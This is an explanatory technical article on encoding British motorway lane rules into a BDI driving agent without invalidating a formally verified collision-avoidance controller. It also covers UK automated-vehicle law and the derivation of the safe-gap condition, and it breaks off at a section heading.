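# Encoding traffic rules in an autonomous agent without breaking its safety constraints

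## Agents, norms and safety constraints

An automated vehicle on a public road has to avoid collisions and follow the rules that other road users rely on, such as the British rule of keeping to the left lane of a motorway except when overtaking. Engineers can write such a rule directly into the program that makes the vehicle's decisions. But the program may already have a mathematical proof that it avoids collisions under stated conditions, and adding a rule changes the program, so the proof may no longer apply.

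A car is doing 70 mph in the left lane of a three-lane motorway, behind a lorry doing 60, so it gains about four and a half metres on the lorry every second. Under the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, a chapter of the official British guide for road users, drivers should keep in the left lane unless overtaking, overtake only on the right and only if sure that it is safe and legal, and return to the left lane when it is safe. A human driver does all this almost without thinking, but in a program somebody has to specify each decision: whether to pass the lorry or slow down behind it, when to pull out, and when to come back.

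### The control system and the agent

Engineers usually divide an autonomous car's software into a control system and an agent. The control system steers, brakes and accelerates. It repeatedly measures or estimates the car's state, calculates a correction from a mathematical model of the car's motion, and applies it. The agent is a program above the control system that chooses its own actions based on what it perceives and its goals. For example, the control system keeps the car in its lane at 70 mph, while the agent decides whether to overtake a lorry. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as a replacement for the human pilot or operator.

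Both parts can be written as a single machine. The traditional form is the hybrid automaton, a set of states with jumps between them, in which each state has its own equations of motion. Dennis and colleagues think this is a poor fit for systems with complicated decisions to make, because the decision rules are hard to read or reuse when they are mixed in with the equations. Checking also takes more computation, because the speeds and positions possible in one state depend on those in the state before, so a tool often has to analyse the whole automaton at once. However, if the two parts are separated, the well-developed checking tools for hybrid automata no longer apply directly, and the agent needs a checking method of its own.

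The control system and the agent also need a translator between them, because the control system works in real numbers (the lorry is 71.3 metres ahead) while the agent reasons with short statements that are either true or false. Dennis and colleagues use a component called an abstraction engine, which turns sensor measurements into statements such as "car ahead in lane". A statement that reaches the agent this way is called a percept. If the percept "safe to move right" is wrong, even a faultless agent will pull out into another car.

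The agent in the motorway example is a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, such as that there is a car ahead or that the right lane is safe, and they may be incomplete or mistaken. Its desires are its long-term goals, such as driving at the speed limit. Its intentions are the goals it is acting on now, such as getting past the lorry in front. A programmer supplies the agent's plans in advance. Each plan lists the actions to take for a given event or goal when a stated condition, called its guard, holds. For example, one plan for getting past the lorry might be to move right if the agent believes the right lane is safe. Another plan for the same goal applies when the agent lacks that belief, and its action is to wait until the right lane is safe.

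A belief is an entry in the program's memory that other software can look up, and none of this vocabulary implies that the car has a mind. Much of the appeal is that, after a near miss, an investigator can check what information the agent had and what goal it was pursuing when it pulled out. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose the same division for robots that inspect nuclear waste stores, though they had yet to build the design. In their design, a BDI agent would make high-level choices, such as which waypoint to visit next, because its logic is explicit and so relatively easy to inspect and verify. Machine learning would do narrower jobs, such as classifying images.

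### Norms and safety constraints

A norm is a rule that requires, prohibits or permits an action, and that the agent is able to break. Deontic logic is the logic of such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists the obligatory, the permissible and the impermissible among its basic notions. Each can be defined from the others. An action is impermissible exactly when the agent is obliged not to do it, and permissible exactly when there is no such obligation.

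Most traffic norms are conditional. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, uses the standard notation O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q is the case". In that notation the lane rule becomes

O(in left lane | not overtaking).

The Highway Code prohibits overtaking on the left, but in congestion, where adjacent lanes are moving at similar speeds, it permits a driver to keep up with the traffic in the left lane even if this means passing cars on the right. Alcaraz treats a permission like this as defeating the general rule wherever its condition holds, so the driver in the faster queue has broken no rule. The lane rule also has an exception for people or vehicles stopped on the hard shoulder. A driver who sees them should move out of the left lane, if it is safe, to give them room.

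*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a norm because it gives priority to another goal. This is a violation rather than an exception, because the norm still applies and the action remains prohibited. The same work contrasts norms with physical constraints, which an agent's state must always satisfy. For example, a car can break a rule against staying in the middle lane unnecessarily, but it cannot brake harder than its tyres allow.

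A safety constraint is a condition on actions that a proof of collision avoidance depends on, for instance that the car accelerates only when the gap to the vehicle in front is sufficient. Physics does not enforce this condition, since a car can accelerate ten metres behind a lorry, and it does not come from custom or law. If the car violates the constraint, the proof no longer applies.

Breaching a norm usually does less harm than breaching a safety constraint. A car that sits in the middle lane beside an empty left lane irritates other drivers and wastes road space, but usually nobody gets hurt. By contrast, tailgating is a factor in one in eight collisions on England's motorways and major A-roads and contributes to an average of 147 deaths and serious injuries there a year, according to *Too close for comfort?* (2025) by National Highways, the company that runs those roads. In a survey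 for the company, 43% of drivers admitted to tailgating at least occasionally. These figures describe human drivers, so they don't give the risk for an automated car. They do suggest that drivers mostly get away with a short gap until the vehicle in front brakes hard, which is a reason to want a proof that the car keeps a safe distance rather than rely on a good driving record.

Some rules are both norms and safety constraints, or nearly so. Rule 126, in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, sets a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, and at least double that in the wet. At 70 mph, two seconds is about 62 metres. The rule is plainly a norm, since drivers can break it and the police can penalise them for tailgating, but it has the same purpose as the gap condition in a safety proof. The two gaps can differ because a proof typically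 derives its gap from the speeds of both vehicles, their braking power and a reaction time, while the two-second rule depends only on the speed of the car behind. If a much faster car cuts in 30 metres ahead and pulls away, the gap is shorter than two seconds but the proof's condition may well still hold, so an engineer who wants the agent to meet both requirements has to encode each one.

### Preventing a breach or reasoning about it

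A designer can make an agent comply with a rule in two basic ways. The first, which researchers call regimentation, is to build the agent so that it cannot break the rule. The second is to represent the rule inside the agent and let the agent reason about whether to comply.

Prevention is attractive where a violation could kill someone, but *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that it leaves no room for exceptional circumstances, such as an agent needing to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Designers also cannot prevent every violation. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that where a norm concerns a physical state of a building, design can rule out a command that would breach the norm, but not the breach itself. The same applies on roads, which is why a safety constraint is a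 condition on actions. A car cannot guarantee that there will always be 62 metres of clear road ahead, because another vehicle can pull into the space, but the designer can guarantee that the agent never issues the command to accelerate when the gap is too short.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) compares several agent designs, which differ in how much freedom they give an agent to violate norms. In the BOID design, "socially responsible" agents always choose actions that fulfil their obligations, which prevents violations. The Nu-BDI design and an extension of the NoA design let the agent violate a norm while trying to limit the resulting harm. Some agents also detect their own violations and record them as new beliefs, which can then trigger a plan. On the motorway, such a car could notice that it had stayed in the overtaking lane too long after passing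 the lorry, and adopt the goal of moving back.

Deliberation suits conventions like "keep left", because nobody can list in advance every good reason for an exception, such as a flooded left lane. It is a poor way to handle the gap condition, where one misjudged exception could be fatal. The motorway agent of Dennis and colleagues treats the two kinds of rule differently. The safety conditions are guards on the plans that accelerate or change lane. "Keep left" is a goal that the agent always tries to achieve, though it has to wait when moving left is unsafe. The agent does not deliberate in the full sense, because it never weighs up whether the lane rule is worth obeying.

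### Always, eventually and model checking

Proving anything about such an agent requires an exact specification of what it should do over time. The usual starting point is a run, the sequence of states a system passes through. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its possible runs are in that set.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as "The car never pulls out while it believes the right lane is unsafe." If a run breaks the property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as "The car eventually returns to the left lane." No finite stretch of driving can violate it, because the good thing might still happen.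 If the car is still in the middle lane after an hour, the property has not yet failed. Adding a deadline, say thirty seconds, turns it into a safety property, because it then fails once the deadline passes without the car returning.

Temporal logic writes these with two operators, □ for "always" (at all future moments) and ◇ for "eventually" (at some future moment):

- □(car pulls out → agent believes the right lane is safe)
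- ◇(car is in the left lane)

The operators □ (always) and ◇ (eventually) can be combined. For example, the formula □(lorry passed → ◇ car is in the left lane) means that whenever the car passes a lorry, it eventually returns to the left lane. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the car stays out until it has passed the lorry" combines the safety property that the car must not come back before it has passed with the liveness property that it must eventually pass.

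"Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not concern danger. For example, "The car never uses the middle lane when the left lane is free" is a safety property, though it expresses a norm and breaking it would rarely hurt anyone. Liveness matters because safety properties alone are too easy to satisfy, since a car can avoid ever pulling out at the wrong moment by staying parked.

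Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a finite model or program for a violation of a stated property. For the lane-change property above, the checker would try the agent with every combination of percepts at every step, looking for a run in which it pulls out without believing that the right lane is safe. A test drive would cover only some of these runs. For liveness properties, the search often finds a run in which the environment prevents the agent from satisfying the property. If the left lane never has a gap, for example, the car never returns to it, and the engineer has to add an explicit assumption about traffic before the property can hold.

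Dennis and colleagues apply this search to the agent alone, with no model of the road. Instead of checking □ ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they therefore check □ B ¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes that". This gives a guarantee about the agent's decisions but, as they acknowledge, not about what happens when the car's radar misses a lorry. They think full verification of a system together with the real world is impossible anyway, and that it is better to state the assumptions openly than to hide them in a model of the environment.

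### Adding norms to a proved controller

The motorway agent is based on a cruise controller that Loos and colleagues had already proved free of collisions for any number of cars and lanes. The proof requires a car to meet certain conditions when it accelerates or changes lane, but it doesn't specify which permitted action the car should take. The controller also has no goal of reaching the speed limit and no rule about keeping left. Dennis and colleagues kept the safety conditions and added driving goals and the Highway Code's lane rules.

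An addition like this could go wrong. Suppose a programmer writes the lane rule as "if there is no car ahead in this lane, move left". Once the car pulls out to pass a lorry, the lane ahead is clear, so the new rule applies and the agent steers into the lorry's side. The rule is a fair rendering of the Highway Code. The original proof is still correct, but it no longer covers this car, because it assumes that the car changes lane only when it is safe to do so. Two plans that are harmless separately can also interfere, for example if the goal of returning left becomes active halfway through a move to the right.

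Dennis and colleagues aim to show that the added normative and goal-directed behaviour does not affect the agent's ability to obey the safety constraints. Specifically, they want to show that in every run, whatever percepts it receives, the agent accelerates or changes lane only when it believes that it is safe to do so. They do not redo the safety analysis, and they assume that the percept "safe" is calculated correctly.

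## What the Highway Code and the law ask of an automated vehicle

The motorway agent's lane rule comes from the Highway Code, which was written for human drivers. Before encoding the rule, a developer has to work out which parts of the Code are law and which are advice, and what the phrase "keep left unless overtaking" leaves out. The answers also affect whether a car may drive itself on British roads, because the test Parliament has set for automated vehicles depends partly on traffic law.

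### MUST and "should"

The Highway Code mixes legal requirements with advice. According to its *Introduction*, the words MUST and MUST NOT mark a legal requirement, and a reference under the rule identifies the legislation that creates the offence. For example, drivers MUST NOT exceed a speed limit shown in a red circle (rule 261, which cites the Road Traffic Regulation Act). The other rules are advice, including those that use "do" and "do not" instead of "should". Ignoring "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking", for instance, is not an offence in itself, because the rule has no MUST.

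The advice still matters in court. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to follow the Code does not on its own expose anyone to prosecution, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure "as tending to establish or negative any liability" ("negative" here means disprove). In a 2009 Court of Appeal case in the National Archives' collection, counsel used this provision against three men who had stayed near their car on a flyover after a spillage. He argued that they were partly to blame for what happened because the Code advises people to move to a safer place.

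Ignoring the Code's advice can also help to prove an offence. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it a crime to drive without due care and attention, which it defines as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can use the Code to judge that standard. Rule 126 lists tailgating as an example of dangerous or careless driving, although the two-second gap is only advice ("should").

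An engineer therefore has to encode the other rules as well as the MUST rules. It makes sense to treat a MUST as a prohibition with a fixed list of exceptions, and a "should" as a default that the agent may depart from if it can record a reason.

The Highway Code also changes, since the Secretary of State can revise it, usually after laying the changes before Parliament for forty days. According to the Code's *Updates*, the advice to move over for people stopped on the hard shoulder was added to rule 264 in September 2021, and rules 160 and 163 changed in January 2022. The motorway agent dates from 2013, so its programmers worked from an earlier version.

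An older official version, the Highway Code's *Motorway lane discipline*, told drivers to use the left-hand lane "when the road ahead is clear". Northern Ireland's separate Code has the same phrase, in nidirect's *Motorways (253 to 273)*. The older wording needs a different program from the current one because it depends on the state of the road, so the agent needs a percept for "road ahead clear". The current wording depends on what the driver is doing, so the agent has to track whether it is overtaking. A car used in both Scotland and Northern Ireland would need both programs.

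### The lane and overtaking rules

Rules 160 and 163, in the Highway Code section *Using the road (159 to 203)*, apply to roads in general, while Rules 264, 267 and 268 are specific to motorways. None of these five rules uses the word MUST.

| Rule | Main wording | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | "keep to the left, unless road signs or markings indicate otherwise" | Exceptions for overtaking, turning right, and passing parked vehicles or pedestrians |
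| 163 | "Overtake only when it is safe and legal to do so" | Pass quickly, leave plenty of room and move back without cutting in. Pass on the left only if the vehicle in front is signalling right and there is room, or in slow queues |
| 264 | "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking" | Return when it is safe. Move out to give room to people stopped at the roadside |
| 267 | "Overtake only on the right" | Be sure it is safe and legal. Check mirrors, blind spot, speeds and the lane to be joined |
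| 268 | "Do not overtake on the left" | In congestion, drivers may keep up with their own lane. No weaving between lanes |

Even for motorways alone, "keep left unless overtaking" omits a good deal. Besides the exceptions for congestion and stopped vehicles, the Highway Code has rules on the following:

- Which lane is the left lane. The hard shoulder doesn't count, except on motorways that use it as an extra lane, and then only while a speed limit is showing above it (rule 269). Drivers MUST NOT use a lane closed by a red X (rule 258), so the usable left lane may be the second one across.
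- Lanes that leave the motorway. At some junctions a lane leads straight off the road, and a driver who is staying on should keep out of it (rule 266). A driver who is leaving should get into the left lane well before the exit (rule 273), which may mean not overtaking the next lorry.
- Joining. A driver who has just joined should stay in the left lane for long enough to adjust to the traffic before thinking about overtaking (rule 259).
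- The type of vehicle. A car with a trailer MUST NOT use the right-hand lane of a motorway with three or more lanes, except in prescribed circumstances (rule 265). An agent that always overtakes by moving one lane to the right would break this rule as soon as somebody attached a caravan.
- Speed. Overtaking does not suspend the speed limit (rule 261), even if the lorry is only slightly slower than the car.
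- Other people's manoeuvres. A driver should hold a steady course and speed while someone else overtakes, and then drop back if that vehicle takes up the two-second gap (rule 168).
- When an overtake ends. Drivers should go back to the left when it is safe, but no rule covers the case of two lorries 200 metres apart. A car gaining 10 mph on them needs about 45 seconds to cover that gap. Some drivers would move back in and others would stay out.

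Most of these are easy to encode once the engineer knows about them, because each depends on a map, a sign or a fact about the vehicle. The last is harder, because the engineer has to decide something the Code leaves to the driver.

### What makes the rules hard to encode

Some rules are written for a driver with a human body. Under rule 160, drivers should keep both hands on the wheel where possible, and under rule 267 they should take a quick sideways glance into the blind spot. An engineer has to encode the purpose of these rules rather than the actions they describe, for instance by requiring a recent sensor reading of the area beside the car.

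Vague terms are a bigger problem. Under rule 267, drivers should make sure the lane they are joining is "sufficiently clear ahead and behind", but the rule gives no distance. A distance alone wouldn't be enough, because the gap needed also depends on the cars' speeds. If a car pulls out at 60 mph with another car 50 metres behind it in the new lane, and neither changes speed, the second car closes the gap in about 11 seconds at 70 mph and in less than 4 seconds at 90 mph.

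Rule 133 has a firmer test, that changing lane should not force anybody else to change course or speed, but in heavy traffic a strict reading would leave the car stuck behind the lorry for miles. The engineer therefore has to choose a threshold. In an agent like the one on the motorway, that threshold helps determine the percept "safe to move right", and a proof about the agent's decisions takes the percept as given.

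Exceptions cause a different kind of trouble because they are scattered. Rule 129 of the Highway Code covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. Drivers MUST NOT cross that line, except to reach a side road or premises when it is safe. The rule then also lets drivers cross "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle doing 10 mph or less.

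Suppose an automated car catches up with a cyclist on such a road. If the cyclist is riding at 9 mph, the exception applies and the car may cross the line. It may not do so if the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, and on a narrow road it will then have to wait behind, because rule 163 advises leaving at least 1.5 metres of space. If the sensors measure the cyclist's speed as 10 mph, give or take 1, the agent can't tell whether the exception applies, and the cautious choice is to wait. Rule 129 on its own also seems to let a car cross the line to pass a queue at traffic lights, since those vehicles are stationary. Rule 167 advises against this in its list of places where drivers should not overtake. Several logics can express exceptions like these fairly easily, but someone must first identify them all.

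Other rules depend on what people are about to do. Under rule 170, a driver waiting at a junction should not assume that a vehicle from the right "signalling left will actually turn". Yet rule 163 lets a driver overtake on the left when the vehicle in front is signalling right. The agent therefore needs separate beliefs for "that car is signalling" and "that car will turn", and the programmer has to decide which belief each plan may rely on.

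Courts have faced the same question about human drivers. *Vulnerable road users*, a document from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, quotes a 1949 case in which Lord Uthwatt accepted that drivers need not foresee every kind of foolishness, but thought they should allow for kinds that experience shows to be common. A court can apply that standard after an accident, but a programmer has to decide beforehand which kinds of foolishness are common enough to plan for.

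The hierarchy of road users, which the government added in January 2022, is the hardest part to turn into a condition on actions. It places the people most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians and cyclists, at the top. Under rule H1, those in charge of the most dangerous vehicles "bear the greatest responsibility to take care and reduce the danger they pose". This principle gives no numerical weights and doesn't settle which rule should give way when two conflict. Rules H2 and H3 are more concrete. Drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians crossing it, and drivers should not cut across cyclists going straight ahead.

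A motorway avoids much of this. Rule 253 bans pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders, and there are normally no oncoming vehicles. That makes it a sensible place to start, but success there is weak evidence that the same method would work in a town centre.

### "Safely and legally"

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a "self-driving test" that a vehicle must pass before the Secretary of State can authorise it to drive itself in Great Britain. Under section 1, the vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously, meaning that its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road ready to intervene immediately. It must also be capable of doing this "safely and legally".

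Under section 1(7), a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard". This is nearly circular, and the Act leaves the detail to a separate statement of safety principles. A vehicle travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Section 44 defines an infraction as anything the vehicle does, while driving itself, that would be an offence if a person were in control, or that would make somebody liable to a penalty charge.

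For offences, the assessor has to assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary person's state of mind. This seems to exclude offences that require intention or knowledge, but speeding requires neither, so it still counts.

The word "legally" therefore covers the MUST rules but only some of the advice. An automated car that sits in the middle lane beside an empty left lane commits an infraction only if a human doing the same would be guilty of an offence such as careless driving.

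Neither definition requires perfection. Model checking can show that an agent never chooses to exceed what it believes is the speed limit, which would be useful evidence of a low risk of speeding. The Secretary of State would also need to know how often the car misreads speed limit signs.

Section 1(3) ties the test to particular locations and circumstances, so a vehicle could pass for motorways but fail for towns. This helps anyone who encodes rules by hand, because a motorway-only car doesn't need the rules for roundabouts.

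Once a vehicle is authorised, the Secretary of State may, but need not, suspend or withdraw permission over a single infraction, without the company's agreement. The Act also provides powers to investigate "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed an infraction. An agent with explicit beliefs and goals would make this easier, because investigators could see from its records that it mistook a 50 mph sign for an 80. These parts of the Act were not yet in force in June 2026. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

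### The draft safety principles

The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026, in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first of the draft's ten principles is that a self-driving vehicle should follow both traffic law and the Highway Code.

This could bring "keep left" into the test in another way. The Secretary of State must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely, and Principle 1 refers to the whole Code without separating MUST from "should". A car that habitually stayed in the middle lane might then count as less safe even if it had never committed an infraction. But "particular regard" is a duty to take the principles seriously, so it probably doesn't require a car to follow every piece of advice every time.

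The draft sets the safety standard at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department argues that this level is already better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard would delay deployment and depart from a planned United Nations regulation. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines. In public workshops for the department, participants often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

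The draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, to make the phrase more definite. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large-scale deployments, so the department doesn't expect enough data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. Collision rates vary between types of road, and the police records behind them are unreliable in some areas. Collision data would also come too late, because the Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it is on the road.

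These are good reasons not to rely on a collision target at authorisation, but they don't rule out measuring behaviour. For example, an assessor could count how often a car moves back to the left within a set time of passing a lorry, which would take far fewer miles than measuring a collision rate. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics.

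The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response by early December. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve a statement.

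## The safety constraints: when a car may accelerate or change lane

The motorway agent's safety constraints come from an adaptive cruise controller, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) derived the constraints in *Adaptive Cruise Control* and proved that they prevent collisions on a straight road.

### A hybrid program for two cars

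The proof starts with two cars in one lane, a leader and a follower. Each has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, with the subscript l for the leader and f for the follower. Four constants apply to every car:

- A is the maximum acceleration.
- B is the hardest that any car can brake.
- b is the braking that every car can manage at least, so B ≥ b > 0.
- ε is the longest time a car can take to react.

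Loos and colleagues describe the two cars with a hybrid program, a formal description that combines discrete control choices with continuous motion. The program alternates between a control step and a motion step, any number of times. In the control step the leader picks any acceleration between −B and A. The follower's part is more restrictive:

```
  (a_f := *;  ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ −b))
∪ (?Safe;  a_f := *;  ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ A))
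∪ (?(v_f = 0);  a_f := 0)
```

Here `a_f := *` sets the acceleration to any number at all, the question mark tests a condition and rules out any run that fails it, and ∪ is a free choice between alternatives. The follower therefore has three options:

1. It may always brake, at any rate between b and B.
2. If the gap is safe, it may do anything its engine and brakes allow.
3. If it has stopped, it may stay where it is. (Cars in the model cannot reverse, so without this option a stopped car would have no legal move.)

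In the motion step, position changes at rate v and velocity at rate a for at most ε seconds. Then the cars choose again.

The second option covers holding a steady speed as well as accelerating. If the gap is not safe, the follower must brake at b or harder. The proof therefore requires more than "accelerate only when it is safe", since an agent that obeyed only that rule could stay at 70 mph and hit a slowing lorry.

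### Deriving the safe gap

In the worst case, the follower has just chosen to accelerate at A when the leader brakes at B, and the follower takes the full time ε to react. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The condition follows in four steps:

1. During the reaction time the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε.
2. It then brakes at b, which takes (v_f + Aε)²/(2b). Multiplied out, this is v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f).
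3. Its total distance is the sum of the two, v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f).
4. The leader stops after v_l²/(2B).

The follower has to stop short of the leader, so the gap is safe if

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The formula treats cars as points, so an engineer also has to add a car's length.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², and ε = 0.5 s. The follower covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it reacts, then covers another 96.1 metres while braking. The leader stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be more than 55.1 metres.

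Most of this gap (33.75 metres) comes from assuming that the follower may have weaker brakes than the leader. If every car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², about 19 metres would be enough. Doubling the reaction time to one second would raise the gap from 55 to about 77 metres.

The result is a little shorter than the Highway Code's two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed. But when a car doing 70 mph follows a lorry doing 60, the safety constraint requires about 75 metres and the two-second rule about 62, so the car could follow the Code's advice and still violate the constraint.

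### A missing term

Dennis and colleagues omit the term εv_f from the condition, leaving only Aε²/2 in the second bracket. Loos and colleagues include the term in both versions of the original paper, a conference paper and a longer technical report. The derivation also requires it, because the follower covers a distance of εv_f at its existing speed before it reacts.

Without the term, the gap in the example falls from 55.1 to 34.1 metres. This is only 35 centimetres more than the cars would need if both braked at the same instant, so it allows for almost no reaction time. If the follower accelerated at that distance and the leader then braked as hard as possible, the follower would need 21 metres more than it had and would hit the stationary leader at about 14.5 m/s (32 mph).

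The omission is probably a copying slip. Dennis and colleagues tested their agent in a simple Java simulation, which calculated whether the gap was safe and passed the result to the agent as a percept. The slip would matter if the simulation used the formula as printed. It does not affect their model checking, which takes the percept "safe" as given and so could not have revealed the slip.

### Why the two cars never collide

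Loos and colleagues say that the follower is "safely behind" the leader, written f ≪ l, if it is behind the leader, neither car is reversing, and

x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

Each side is the point where a car would stop if it braked now, the follower with the weakest brakes and the leader with the strongest. Unlike the safe-gap condition, this has no allowance for reaction time. It has to hold at every moment, while the safe-gap condition looks ahead to the follower's next chance to react. The theorem for two cars is

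(f ≪ l) → [llc](f ≪ l),

where llc ("local lane control") is the hybrid program and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In words, a follower that starts safely behind the leader stays safely behind it.

One can check by hand that the safe-gap condition always keeps the follower's stopping point short of the leader's. The leader's stopping point never moves backwards, because the leader cannot brake harder than B. If the follower brakes at b or harder, its own stopping point never moves forwards. If it accelerates instead, its stopping point advances by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) before the follower can choose again, which is exactly the margin in the safe-gap condition.

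This rules out a collision. The follower's brakes are assumed to be no better than the leader's, so if the cars touched, the follower could have the nearer stopping point only if it were moving more slowly. But a slower car cannot have just caught up with a faster one.

For the formal version, Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that helps construct and check proofs about hybrid systems. They split the proof into fifteen cases, according to whether each car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, and which option the follower uses. In the branch they describe, they proved the worst combination first, then showed that gentler braking by the leader or gentler acceleration by the follower could only make the situation safer. They supplied one key formula by hand, and KeYmaera then completed most of the remaining proof.

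The theorem holds for any values of the four constants, but those values must match the actual cars. If, on a wet road, the follower can brake at only 3 m/s² while the leader, with better tyres, can still brake at 8, the follower needs a gap of about 119 metres at 30 m/s. The theorem does not cover a controller still set to b = 5.

### From two cars to a motorway

Safe behaviour in small groups of cars does not guarantee a safe motorway. Loos and colleagues describe two cars that change into the same lane at once, one in front of a third car and one behind it. If the third car has to slow down for one and speed up for the other, it cannot do both. They therefore built the proof in stages, each of which relies on what the previous stage proved.

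In the second stage, any number of cars share one lane, and each applies the two-car rule to the car directly ahead. Reaction delays cannot add up along the queue and leave a car near the back too little room to stop, because "safely behind" carries over from car to car. If the third car can stop short of the second, and the second short of the first, then the third can also stop short of the first. Each controller reads only the position and speed of the car ahead and sets only its own car's acceleration, so the two-car proof applies to each pair separately.

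In the third stage, cars enter and leave the lane. From the point of view of a single lane, a car that changes lane simply appears or disappears. Disappearing is always safe for the cars that remain, since the car behind is already safely behind the next one along. A car n may appear only if

(F(n) ≪ n) ∧ (n ≪ L(n)),

where F(n) is the car behind it and L(n) the car in front. In other words, the new car has to be safely behind the car in front, and the car behind has to be safely behind the new car.

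The last stage adds more lanes. A car changing lane occupies both for a while, so in the model it appears in the new lane first and disappears from the old one when it is fully across. Lanes affect each other only through these arrivals and departures, so the proof for one lane covers all of them.

The entry test quantifies the Highway Code's phrase "sufficiently clear". With the same braking figures as before, the car that pulls out at 60 mph, 50 metres in front of another, needs a gap of about 53 metres if the car behind is doing 70 mph and 117 metres if it is doing 90. The lane change fails the test in both cases.

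However, the test includes no reaction time, because every car in the model chooses again as soon as the new car appears. A real driver would take a moment to notice, so an engineer would be wise to use the full safe-gap condition for the car behind as well, which raises the required gap from 53 metres to about 75.

The test also permits some lane changes that meet the safety constraint but breach a norm. Rule 133 of the Highway Code advises against forcing other drivers to change speed. If the gap is 55 metres, the test allows the lane change, but the car behind then has less than its safe gap and has to brake at 5 m/s² or more straight away.

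The full theorem applies to a straight motorway on which every car uses a controller of this kind. It assumes that accurate information reaches each car within ε, and that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once. Loos and colleagues leave curved lanes, sensor errors and unsynchronised clocks to future work.

The two-car theorem is still useful on a road shared with human drivers, because it restricts only the follower and lets the leader do anything physically possible. But it requires the follower to start at a safe distance behind the leader, so it does not guarantee safety when a human driver cuts in 10 metres ahead and then brakes hard.

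### A control envelope

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) calls a set of permitted actions, like the follower's three options, a "control envelope". The theorem covers every possible run, so it also covers any controller that always chooses from the envelope.

The safety constraints allow very different driving styles. A cautious car might stay 100 metres behind a lorry for an hour. An online demonstration of the model, Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control*, uses a more impatient style, in which each car speeds up when it is safely behind the next one and slows down when it is not. Another designer might choose accelerations that save fuel or keep passengers comfortable. If Loos and colleagues had proved only one of these styles safe, every change of style would need a new proof. Because the constraints leave these choices open, a rule such as "keep left" can also select among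 the permitted actions.

Refinement replaces a system with a more specific one whose every run was already possible in the original. If no run of the original ends in a collision, no run of the refined system does either. Strauss and Mitsch refined an envelope into controllers that make one definite choice in each situation, then translated them into Python with a method that preserves the safety proof. Translating formulas this way avoids the risk of copying errors like the missing εv_f. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* similarly proves that a general class of designs is safe, then proves that one particular cruise controller belongs to it.

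An envelope can be safe but inefficient. In *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied how long the controller in a car that relies on wireless updates should allow for an update to arrive. A longer wait makes the update more likely to get through, but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

A real car may not behave like the model. A monitor can check this while the car drives by testing whether the hybrid program could have produced each new measurement from the last. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied this idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii proved properties of a model that allows any steering and acceleration within bounds, then checked recordings of the real software running in simulators against the model's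 assumptions. The proof concerns how closely a car follows a planned path (the simulated cars came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of their targets), so it doesn't replace a proof about gaps between cars.

### The gap rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

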